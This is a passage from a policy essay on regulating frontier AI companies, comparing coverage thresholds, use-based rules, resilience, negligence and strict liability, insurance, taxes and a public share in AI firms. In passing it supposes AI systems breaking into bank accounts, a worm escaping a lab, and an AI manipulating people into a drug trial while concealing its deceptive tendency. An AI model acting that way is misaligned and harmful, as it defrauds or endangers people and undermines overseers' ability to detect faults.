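The problem is smaller if outsiders do the testing. A law could require every company above a neutral threshold, such as the $1 billion in spending, to admit outside testers, and could add further duties if they found a dangerous ability. The company would then gain nothing by not knowing what its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a clearly dangerous ability might justify extra duties, if legislators write the legal test cautiously.

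### How the main triggers compare

The European Union uses both a numerical threshold and an official's judgement to identify models with systemic risk. Its AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

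A developer whose model passes the Act's line of 10^25 operations can argue that it is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or sound;
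- results on tests of ability, including how independently the model can work and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market (presumed high from 10,000 registered business users);
- the number of registered end users.

The definition compares each model with the best of its time, so it could stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that can help a thief break into a bank in 2026 may be just as useful to the thief in 2028, when newer models have surpassed it.

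California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally based coverage on a developer's spending on computing, but in 2026 the state replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. Ziosi and co-authors list which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make in carrying out SB 53, and the law requires a state department to review its definitions every year.

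Two proposals would go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax "systemically important" AI companies.

| Law or proposal | What the trigger looks at | Threshold |
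|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
| California SB 53 | The model, then the company | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The model, then the company | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
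| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The model, then the harm | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe; liability begins only if it does |
| Sanders bill | The company | More than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | The company | More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development |

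### Alder, Birch and Cedar

Three invented companies show how much the choice matters. Alder, the leading developer from the comparison with banks, earns $30 billion a year and spends $15 billion on research. Its largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and 400,000 businesses in the EU are registered to use it.

Birch has 60 employees, earns $40 million a year and spends $80 million on research. It has found a very efficient way to train a model on computer code, using only 8 × 10^24 operations. The model is mediocre at most things, but it is as good as Alder's at breaking into computers. Birch has 2,000 business users in the EU.

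Cedar designs chips. It sells $100 billion of them a year to AI data centres and spends $10 billion on chip research, but it has never trained a general-purpose model.

| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only if the Commission designates its model | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Yes, if its model causes a catastrophe | No | No |
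| Sanders bill | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | No |

Every trigger covers Alder, which is also the easiest company to identify without a law. Only the EU's trigger could cover Birch, and the Commission might struggle to apply it, because it would have to argue that a model with one outstanding skill was equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. Birch also has only 2,000 business users, far fewer than the number at which the Act presumes high reach.

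Now suppose Alder were as efficient as Anthropic claims to be and had never trained a model with more than 6 × 10^25 operations, but had the same revenue, number of users and model capabilities. California, New York and the Future of Life Institute's bill would no longer cover it. The EU, the Sanders bill and the spending trigger still would. A trigger based on company spending is therefore much more reliable than one based on compute for finding the largest developers, but it doesn't cover Birch.

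Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this weakness. If dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". They doubt that strict controls on owning and using capable models would work without international cooperation, and they worry that such controls would restrict personal liberty. They still expect the leading companies to need their own rules, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

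### Which triggers measure impact?

Most of these thresholds are proxies. Regulators use compute to estimate a model's ability, and ability to estimate the harm it might do. Revenue mainly shows that a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, which is worth checking before imposing an expensive duty but is not evidence of danger. Research spending shows which companies are trying to build the most advanced systems, including those that fail.

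The user counts in Annex XIII come closer to measuring impact because they concern what happens outside the company. They are still crude, since a one-person design studio and a hospital network each count as one business user. If people can download a model without registering, the count may miss most of them.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is the only one in the table that measures harm directly. A developer becomes liable if its model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill's compute threshold is therefore hard to defend. Laws that apply before an accident need a proxy for danger, such as compute, but a court applying this bill could look at the harm itself. If Birch's model had killed 100 people, the victims would have to rely on ordinary law because its training fell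 below the threshold. The threshold does give small developers certainty that the bill will never apply to them, though a limit based on company size would do so more directly.

The Sanders bill labels companies "systemically important" based on their income from AI. Unlike the scores for global banks, its definition does not account for how much others depend on a company or how easily customers could replace it. A robotics firm with $250 million in sales qualifies even if its customers could buy the same machines from ten competitors. A non-profit that gave away a model that half the country's hospitals relied on could fall below the threshold, because it might have almost no receipts.

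Receipts are a more reasonable trigger for the bill's actual purpose, which is to give the public a share of the wealth from AI. Cedar belongs in such a law because, as a chip maker, it may profit more from AI than most developers do. But giving Cedar a duty to test chatbots would make little sense.

The bill also has a useful provision under which the Treasury would adjust the 10^25 compute threshold every year to keep pace with more efficient training. If a new method gave the same result with a tenth of the operations, the threshold would fall to 10^24, and Birch's model would be above it (although Birch's receipts would still be too small). The drawback is that the covered level of ability stays fixed while the frontier advances, so after some years the threshold would include models that everyone regarded as ordinary.

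A trigger's effect also depends on which harms the law lists. Current American state bills concentrate on disasters that cause more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas the EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. If Alder gave a million voters the wrong polling date, that would not count as a catastrophe under California's definition.

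### The case for regulating uses

Many people would regulate how customers use a model rather than regulate its developer. The same model may draft an office email and calculate an insulin dose, but a mistake in the dose can kill. The developer often doesn't know what a customer is using the model for, while a medical regulator knows what evidence to demand before anyone uses software to choose a dose.

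Rules on use also solve the problem of Birch. An employer's duty not to discriminate is the same whether it screens applicants with Alder's model, Birch's model or a spreadsheet. Nobody has to count training operations, and the rule doesn't go out of date when training methods change. Most of the documented harm to people's rights, such as wrongful rejection by hiring software, happens at the point of use, and existing discrimination, consumer and product law already covers much of it.

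Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on five or ten developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that a small firm might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would determine who saw the advertisement.

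This objection is strong against HB 1709 but weaker against rules on use in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that an impact assessment could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide loan applications. Texas dropped the bill and in June 2025 enacted a much narrower law, aimed largely at intentional misuse.

Their other, more serious objection is that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can seldom detect this and cannot correct it, and they may be the ones it deceives. Criminals are a similar problem, since breaking into a bank is already illegal and a thief would ignore a requirement to complete an impact assessment. Rules on use therefore suit hiring, lending and medicine well, but they help much less against theft of a model, loss of control or an attack by someone the police cannot catch.

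### The case for resilience

Some researchers think the debate about triggers overstates developers' role. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the models' abilities will. In medicine, for example, they argue that AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, so society will gain more from better ways of testing drugs than from arguing about how capable the models are.

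This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that AI might automate its own research, and they plan to measure progress towards it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in open-ended research. The authors see a growing gap between such work and tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly.

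Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, duties on a few companies can delay the spread of a dangerous skill but cannot prevent it. They favour many kinds of defence and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A bank that can patch its software in a day is safer from Alder's customers, Birch's customers and a skilled human thief, even if a legislature chose the wrong number of operations for its threshold.

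Resilience is the best answer anyone has to the problem of Birch. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely agree, and say massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous abilities spread widely. The disagreement is about how far resilience can replace duties on developers.

Resilience has limits too. It is slow to build, as the banks' trouble with urgent patches shows. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that the benefits of resilience spread so widely that each organisation has too little reason to pay for it. They also acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility for a danger onto the people exposed to it.

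Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, and the developer often knows first. If Alder discovers in March that its next model can break a common type of encryption, banks will benefit far more from hearing about it in March than in September. A duty on Alder to disclose the discovery would make society more resilient. The two approaches are also compatible in practice. Bommasani helped write the 2025 report that first set out California's current approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check what they say.

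### Companies that deploy AI

A focus on developers can also miss the companies that turn a model into a product. Simons and colleagues argue that these companies shape AI's effects on society as much through everyday design choices as through broad policies. They decide which uses to encourage, how much an agent may do without asking and how a customer can stop it. Suppose a software firm builds an agent on Alder's model that orders medicines for hospitals. If the firm lets the agent place orders of any size without a pharmacist's approval, one error could use up a hospital's budget or leave a ward without antibiotics, and Alder might know nothing about the setting.

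They suggest that attention has gone to developers partly for practical reasons. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing, which governments can detect, measure and restrict, and there are few developers to watch. Thousands of firms build agents, many without a large training run. None of the triggers in the table would cover the hospital supplier unless it was also a large developer or had substantial receipts from AI. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts companies that only deploy a model, because they have little ability to test or repair it.

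That exemption is fair for a flaw inside the model but not for the missing approval step, which only the supplier could add. A duty on the supplier fits most naturally in a rule for hospital software. The rule would apply whoever made the model, and equally to a supplier that used an older and simpler program.

### The burden on smaller rivals

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accepts that some duties could be reasonable for true frontier companies but fears that Anthropic's proposed threshold would cover many others. In October 2026 he said that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which set a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he added that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the threshold,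 and that the proposal would help the best-funded laboratories against smaller competitors (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10^27 by showing that some frontier models were less than ten times above the proposed line. But Sacks is right that computing costs are falling. A widely used AI chip from 2022, running at 40% of its top speed, needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford this, and a university department could if computing became ten times cheaper.

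The usual reply is to combine the compute threshold with a test of company size. California imposes its fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic says its lower threshold is meant for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exclude almost every start-up. It would also leave officials more time for the companies most likely to produce something new, which matters because few people in government understand the technology.

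However, every exemption for small companies also exempts Birch, so a legislature has to decide whether it is worse to burden harmless small developers or to exempt one with a dangerous model. The choice is easier if the duties differ in cost. A full safety programme with outside auditors might cost tens of millions of dollars, and it makes sense to require that only from companies like Alder. A short standard test for a few dangerous skills, run and paid for by a public body, would take a small developer some time but little money.

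The American government already has much of what this would require. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. If the law required the same test before the release of any model that scored well on public benchmarks of coding or biology, Birch could not avoid it by training efficiently. Birch would have to pay for further safeguards only if the testers found something dangerous.

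## Can liability and taxes make AI companies bear the costs they cause?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no legislature has worked out when heavier duties should apply. Liability makes the company pay the people it injured, after a court finds it responsible. A tax makes it pay the government for an activity that tends to cause harm, whether or not anyone sues. Both work best when the harm is easy to measure and smaller than the company's wealth, as with a data centre's electricity use but not a pandemic.

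### What negligence law already covers

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers today (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Stricter rules apply to defective products, but American courts have not settled whether a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a state law to settle the question.

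Negligence law can cover a wide range of conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the laboratory and damages millions of machines. In the second, a model told to make money breaks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal writes a worm with a model that had no reasonable safeguards. The developer could plausibly be liable in all three, although courts may disagree about when a developer should have foreseen a criminal's misuse.

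The first real cases involve chatbots and vulnerable people. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a boy's suicide, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four others. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who also killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed it to market despite objections from some of the company's safety researchers.

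More lawsuits alone won't fill the gaps in negligence law. It usually protects people from physical injury and property damage, but only in narrow circumstances from financial loss or distress. Ramakrishnan points out that if a careless developer's AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone, because the developer had no duty to prevent a purely financial loss and the model is not a person the customer can sue. He proposes that courts recognise a duty on developers to guard against acts by a model that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a plain malfunction alone, so that a bereaved family would not need an expensive search through the company's records.

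Courts also seldom ask whether an activity was worth its danger, so a quarry that takes care can keep blasting even when the damage outweighs its profit. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil thinks this is too lenient, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe and the best available practice may not be good enough.

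Lawsuits, like legal duties triggered by danger, can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, since a memo about a risk can help a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan thinks this makes liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", and concludes that outside experts need the power to check that companies are investigating the risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and keep records, and letting them use those records in court as evidence of care.

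### When the damage exceeds the company's wealth

Even a perfect negligence rule cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a company with assets A has a probability p of causing damage D, it expects to pay p times the smaller of D and A. Suppose Alder, the invented leading developer, has $100 billion in assets and insurance, and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster for which it is fully liable.

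| Damage | Expected harm per year | What Alder expects to pay | Share left with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 80% |
| $16 trillion | $16 billion | $100 million | 99.4% |

The last row uses an estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites this estimate as a guide to what an AI-assisted pandemic might do.

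A purely self-interested Alder would therefore turn down some worthwhile safeguards, as the chemical store did with its sprinklers. An emergency plan that cut the damage from $500 billion to $150 billion would save Alder nothing, since either amount would bankrupt it. The $100 billion figure is probably too high, because much of an AI company's value is investors' hope of future profit, which would disappear right after a disaster.

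### Strict liability for catastrophes

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute model bill included in the comparison of triggers, would not require victims of a catastrophe to prove that the developer was careless. It would also bar the developer from arguing in its defense that the model acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller customers. The bill would void clauses that make those customers cover a frontier developer's liability.

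If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. For example, if Alder trained a model that a rival adapted, and it caused $10 billion of damage, a court might attribute 30% of the damage to Alder. The victims could still collect all $10 billion from Alder, which would then have to recover $7 billion from its rival. If the rival were bankrupt, Alder would bear the loss. This rule would protect the victims and give Alder a reason to be careful about who gets its model.

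For five years, a developer that let people download a model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving it or any model derived from it. Free models catch up with the frontier in about half a year, so by the fifth year a criminal would have many equally good alternatives. The original release might therefore have made little difference to the harm, but the developer could still face years of litigation over whether it did.

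Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it charges a company for all the harm it does without paying it for all the good. Suppose a new feature would earn Alder $20 million, bring other people $100 million of benefits that Alder cannot charge for, and cause $30 million of unavoidable harm. Society would gain $90 million, but under strict liability Alder would lose $10 million, so it would not offer the feature. Under negligence law Alder could offer it without paying for the harm, because releasing it was reasonable. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse many people who needed the information.

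Weil and other supporters of strict liability reply that the government can subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because Alder would still lose money on that feature, and nobody could administer a separate subsidy for every kind of answer. The worry is realistic, because lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the vaccine business. In 1986 Congress moved most vaccine claims to a no-fault fund, funded by a small tax on each dose.

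The objection is much weaker against a rule for catastrophes than against one for everyday harm, because few useful features carry a real chance of killing 100 people at once. But the model bill counts all the deaths that one developer's models cause in twelve months, even if they happen separately. A chatbot with a billion users could cause more than 100 deaths a year through occasional bad medical advice, even if its good advice saved thousands of lives. The bill would fit its purpose better if it counted only deaths from a single event or a connected series of events.

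It is also hard to decide what counts as abnormally dangerous. A model that attacks a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but models that find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, are less clear cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could draw these lines only by weighing risks against benefits, as courts already do under negligence law. The bill partly avoids this problem by making liability depend on the size of the harm, but it doesn't require insurance, so a company could still be unable to pay.

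Some legislators want to move in the opposite direction. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports on an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some suits over harm on a similar scale if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. This protection gives companies a clear reason to publish. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company safe from lawsuits has less reason to do more than the rules require, which matters in a field where the rules are likely to be out of date.

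### Damages for near misses

Van der Merwe and colleagues see lawsuits mainly as a supplement to regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability leaves decisions about a model to the people who know most about it and makes them pay if they get it wrong. He accepts that no court can collect damages after human extinction, or $16 trillion from a bankrupt company. He proposes collecting some of the money earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

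Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the developer released a system that deceives people, and a more capable system with the same fault might have hidden that fault until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk too.

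The award for each near miss should be about the damage a catastrophe would do, divided by the number of near misses that occur for each catastrophe. With 1,000 near misses for every $16 trillion pandemic, each award would be $16 billion, which Alder could pay. With only ten, each would be $1.6 trillion, and the company would again be unable to pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, society may need to approve models before release, as it does with medicines.

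One objection is that companies would prevent small, embarrassing accidents and leave the large danger alone. A developer might train its model never to deceive a patient in a trial, without making it any less likely to deceive people when more was at stake. Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This limit is sensible, but a jury would have to decide which precautions reduce the larger risk, and safety researchers still disagree about that.

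A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Jones's calculations showed how much depends on that estimate. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from using them to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The awards Weil proposes would far exceed the compensation for the injuries, and nearly all the risk they covered would be to people outside the case.

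### Insurance

Weil would combine these damages with compulsory insurance. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance would change the behaviour of small companies most. Birch, the invented company whose model is good at breaking into computers, has revenue of $40 million a year and could not pay for a $10 billion cyberattack. If the chance of such an attack were 0.1% a year, $10 billion of cover would cost at least $10 million a year, a quarter of Birch's revenue. A discount for better safeguards would give Birch a reason to adopt them before any lawsuit.

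The same premium could close a harmless start-up if insurers misjudged its risk, and they have almost no accident record to work from. Insurers also cap their payouts, so the public would still bear most of a very large loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that people often overstate how closely insurers supervise their customers. If an insurer takes the premium and never looks at the model, Birch may become less careful because the insurer will pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on good independent tests, much as regulation does.

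### Making rivals share the bill

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in 2025 that frontier AI companies should jointly cover any damages that one of them cannot pay. He modelled this on American insurance guaranty associations, through which the other insurers in a state pay the customers of one that has failed. The proposal also resembles the pooled cover for nuclear reactors.

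If Alder caused $400 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, its rivals would owe the other $300 billion. A rival with a 20% share would owe $60 billion. If the chance of such damage were one in a thousand each year, the rival's expected cost would be $60 million a year. It could therefore justify spending up to $30 million a year to halve Alder's risk, for example by sharing a better way to monitor models. Friedman hopes this incentive would lead AI companies to watch one another and form joint insurance schemes, as many large American law firms have. AI companies understand the technology better than officials do and can react faster.

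He would base each company's share on how risky it was, perhaps using a formula that included its computing and its AI revenue. But computing and revenue measure size, so two equally large companies would owe the same share even if one spent $500 million more on safety. The shares would need to reflect something closer to safety, such as the results of outside audits.

Sharing losses could also spread one company's failure to others. Several rivals might be unable to pay $60 billion, and a hospital leaving Alder would then have no other supplier. State insurance funds reduce this danger by limiting how much each insurer pays in a year. A similar limit for AI would protect the surviving companies but leave victims with more of the loss, at least for some years. Companies would also have to show one another their weaknesses without agreeing on prices or release dates, and competition authorities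 would watch these exchanges closely.

The scheme would help most with disasters that one company could not pay for but the industry could. Six developers with $100 billion each could together cover $600 billion, which would pay for the $500 billion disaster in full but for less than 4% of a $16 trillion pandemic. Lawmakers therefore cannot rely on the threat of liability to prevent such a pandemic.

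### Why optimistic developers are hard to tax

A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit of an activity. It works for factory smoke because an official can measure the smoke and estimate the harm it does. When a company is deciding whether to release a new model, nobody knows the external cost, and the company's honest estimate may be much lower than the regulator's.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem in a mathematical model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or to a test group. In the second, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the product fully or withdraw it. Each user gains u, net of any harm to that user. Each additional user also imposes an expected harm h on each of N households and on the developer. Society benefits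 from a release only if u is at least (N + 1)h, but an unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself and goes ahead whenever u is at least h.

A tax equal to the harm to everyone else closes this gap if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose they disagree about a product that would earn $1 billion and would either be harmless or do $20 billion of damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10%, so the expected harm is $2 billion and the product should not go on sale yet. The developer puts the chance at 1%. If the tax is due only after damage occurs, the developer expects to pay $200 million and releases the product. Strict liability has the same weakness, even for a company rich enough to pay, because an optimistic company does not expect the harm to happen.

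The regulator could instead charge $2 billion in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop an immediate release, but it would leave a problem with testing. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the product was harmless. The developer is 99% sure that it is and values the test at $990 million. The regulator is 90% sure and values it at $900 million. The developer will therefore be willing to expose too many people to the product to get the answer.

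To correct for this, the regulator would have to add $90 million to the tax on testing. A more cautious developer who put the chance of damage at 8% would value the test at $920 million and need an extra charge of only $20 million. The regulator cannot observe what a developer believes, so the optimistic developer would claim to be the cautious one and save $70 million.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer staged release. When the risk is uncertain enough to matter, the regulator limits how many people may take part in a test, then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Britain's financial regulator introduced a similar arrangement, called a regulatory sandbox, in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted one.

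The argument against taxes here does not rule out all of them. Once the test is over, a simple tax works in the model: the regulator charges nothing if the product is beneficial and takes all the revenue if it is harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that confiscating the revenue of any developer who exceeded the permitted number of users would have the same effect as the limit itself. But such a tax would effectively prohibit developers from exceeding the limit.

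Their model also treats the regulator's beliefs as the standard for what is best, so it cannot show what happens when the regulator is too pessimistic and blocks a good product. It assumes that the developer can withdraw the product, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. A small trial can also easily miss a rare danger. If an AI system seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a release to a billion people would harm about 1,000. Staged release suits common faults such as bad medical advice, but experts who deliberately try to misuse the system are needed to test for a catastrophe that one skilled criminal could cause.

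### Matching taxes to harms

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax meant to discourage harm needs a different design from one meant to raise money. Their analysis suggests the following matches.

| Harm | What to tax | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution from generating power | Electricity used, or the pollution itself | The damage varies between power stations |
| Pressure on water supplies | Gallons used, at a local rate | A gallon costs more in a dry town |
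| Unused power capacity | Capacity reserved | Buyers may under-report what they need |
| Lost payroll taxes | Spending on AI services | AI that helps workers pays the same as AI that replaces them |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Probably nothing | A price can look like permission |
| Catastrophe | Unusually high profits | Careful and careless companies pay the same rate |

Electricity and water are the best candidates for a tax because meters already record their use. At Muller's average estimate of $98 of damage per megawatt-hour, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $86 million. The tax would encourage the company to use more efficient chips, but not to clean the exhaust of its own gas turbines. A charge on nitrogen oxides would work much better in Southaven. Where a carbon tax exists, it would overlap with either charge, so the rate would have to allow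 for what the company already pays.

Relocation is a serious problem for taxes on data centres. Virginia's lawmakers recently approved a tax that, according to Faivre and Cen, appears to be the first in the United States tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A company can avoid this tax by building in the next state, where the power may be dirtier. Most training runs can move because nobody needs the computers nearby. A national tax would reduce relocation within the United States, but some work could still go abroad.

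For catastrophes, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level. This would raise money from the companies that gain most from large models, but if Alder cancelled its safety tests, its tax would stay the same or rise slightly because its profits had risen. The tax could fund safety work by others. The United States set aside up to $10 million in the 2026 budget year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone, at its third-quarter 2026 pace, would raise about $68 million a year.

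Funding oversight is the most convincing use of an AI tax, because nobody has to put a price on extinction and the low rate needed would hardly slow innovation. Politicians could still spend the money elsewhere unless the law reserved it for oversight. Faivre and Cen also warn that well-funded companies may lobby for exemptions that leave smaller rivals paying most of the tax.

### Taxes on using models

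A tax on model use could be a percentage of what a customer spends or a fixed charge per token, the word fragment developers usually use to measure usage. It can apply wherever the customer is, so a developer would gain little by moving its computers abroad. Supporters also see it as a replacement for taxes on wages. An American earning $60,000 and their employer together pay $9,180 a year in payroll taxes, which fund pensions and health care for older people. If a company replaced that worker with $20,000 of AI services, the tax on those services would have to be about 46% to replace the lost revenue.

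A tax that high would discourage many useful purchases. A nurse who used AI to check a prescription would pay the same rate as an employer who used it to replace a call centre's staff. A charge per token would be even less precise, since two models can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same answer. It might also encourage developers to build models that write out less of the reasoning that safety staff monitor.

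Customers could avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on their own computers. Taxing purchases of computing power would catch many of them, but the largest companies could avoid that tax by building their own data centres. Closing these loopholes leads towards taxing the electricity itself, which would also cover training but is easier to escape by moving. Faivre and Cen accept that several taxes may have to work together. A smaller tax on spending would be simpler and could help to pay for unemployment benefits and retraining. But it would do little to make companies build safer models, and they would pass at least part of the cost on to their customers.

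### A public share in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill aims instead for public ownership. It would require each covered company to create new shares and give them to a public fund until the fund held half the company. If Alder had one billion shares, it would issue another billion, and an investor who had owned 1% would own 0.5%. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors.

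According to the bill's findings, AI is a public resource built from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth. The precedent is Alaska's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades, including $1,000 each in 2025. The tax is not Pigouvian, because it does not depend on how much harm a company does. A developer would hand over half its shares whether it had excellent safeguards or none. Evidence about pollution or cyberattacks therefore neither supports nor undermines the tax.

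The argument for sharing the wealth is somewhat persuasive, since the models would be worth little without other people's writing. But much of that writing came from outside the United States, and only Americans would benefit from the fund. The bill also covers companies that make chips or robots, which depend less clearly on that writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed some form of public wealth fund, so the principle has support inside the industry, though neither company proposed giving up half its shares.

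The fund could pay out up to 5% of its value each year, less its running costs. If the covered companies were worth $10 trillion together, the fund would own $5 trillion and could pay out $250 billion, or about $735 per American. But it might not have enough cash, because many young technology companies pay no dividends and the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares.

Innovation would suffer most later, when a company needed more money. For each new share it sold to investors, it would have to give the fund another one free. If Alder wanted to raise $10 billion for a new model, it would have to issue shares worth $20 billion, so its existing owners would lose unless the model added more than $20 billion to the company's value. A project that turned $10 billion into $15 billion would be good for the country, but Alder would have no reason to pay for it with new shares.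 It could borrow the money instead, which would add to the debts that already worry the Bank of England.

Investors could also start their next AI company in Toronto or London, and the government would find it harder to collect shares from a foreign company than to tax its sales to Americans. The government would also own half of the companies it regulates, so a strict safety rule that lowered their value would cost the public fund money. An ordinary profits tax would avoid the penalty on new shares and leave the government with a smaller stake in the companies' success. But it would raise little from a developer that was still making losses, whereas a shareholder can gain from the company's growth years before it makes a profit.

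## Should outside supervisors or the companies' own directors guard the public interest?

Lawsuits and taxes leave a company to decide how careful to be. Many people want someone with less money at stake, such as a government official, an independent auditor or a director with a duty to the public, to help decide whether a model is safe. But current laws mostly require frontier AI companies to describe their own precautions, and hardly anyone outside a company can sue its directors for neglecting the public.

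### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union asks the most of the developers its trigger covers. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay";
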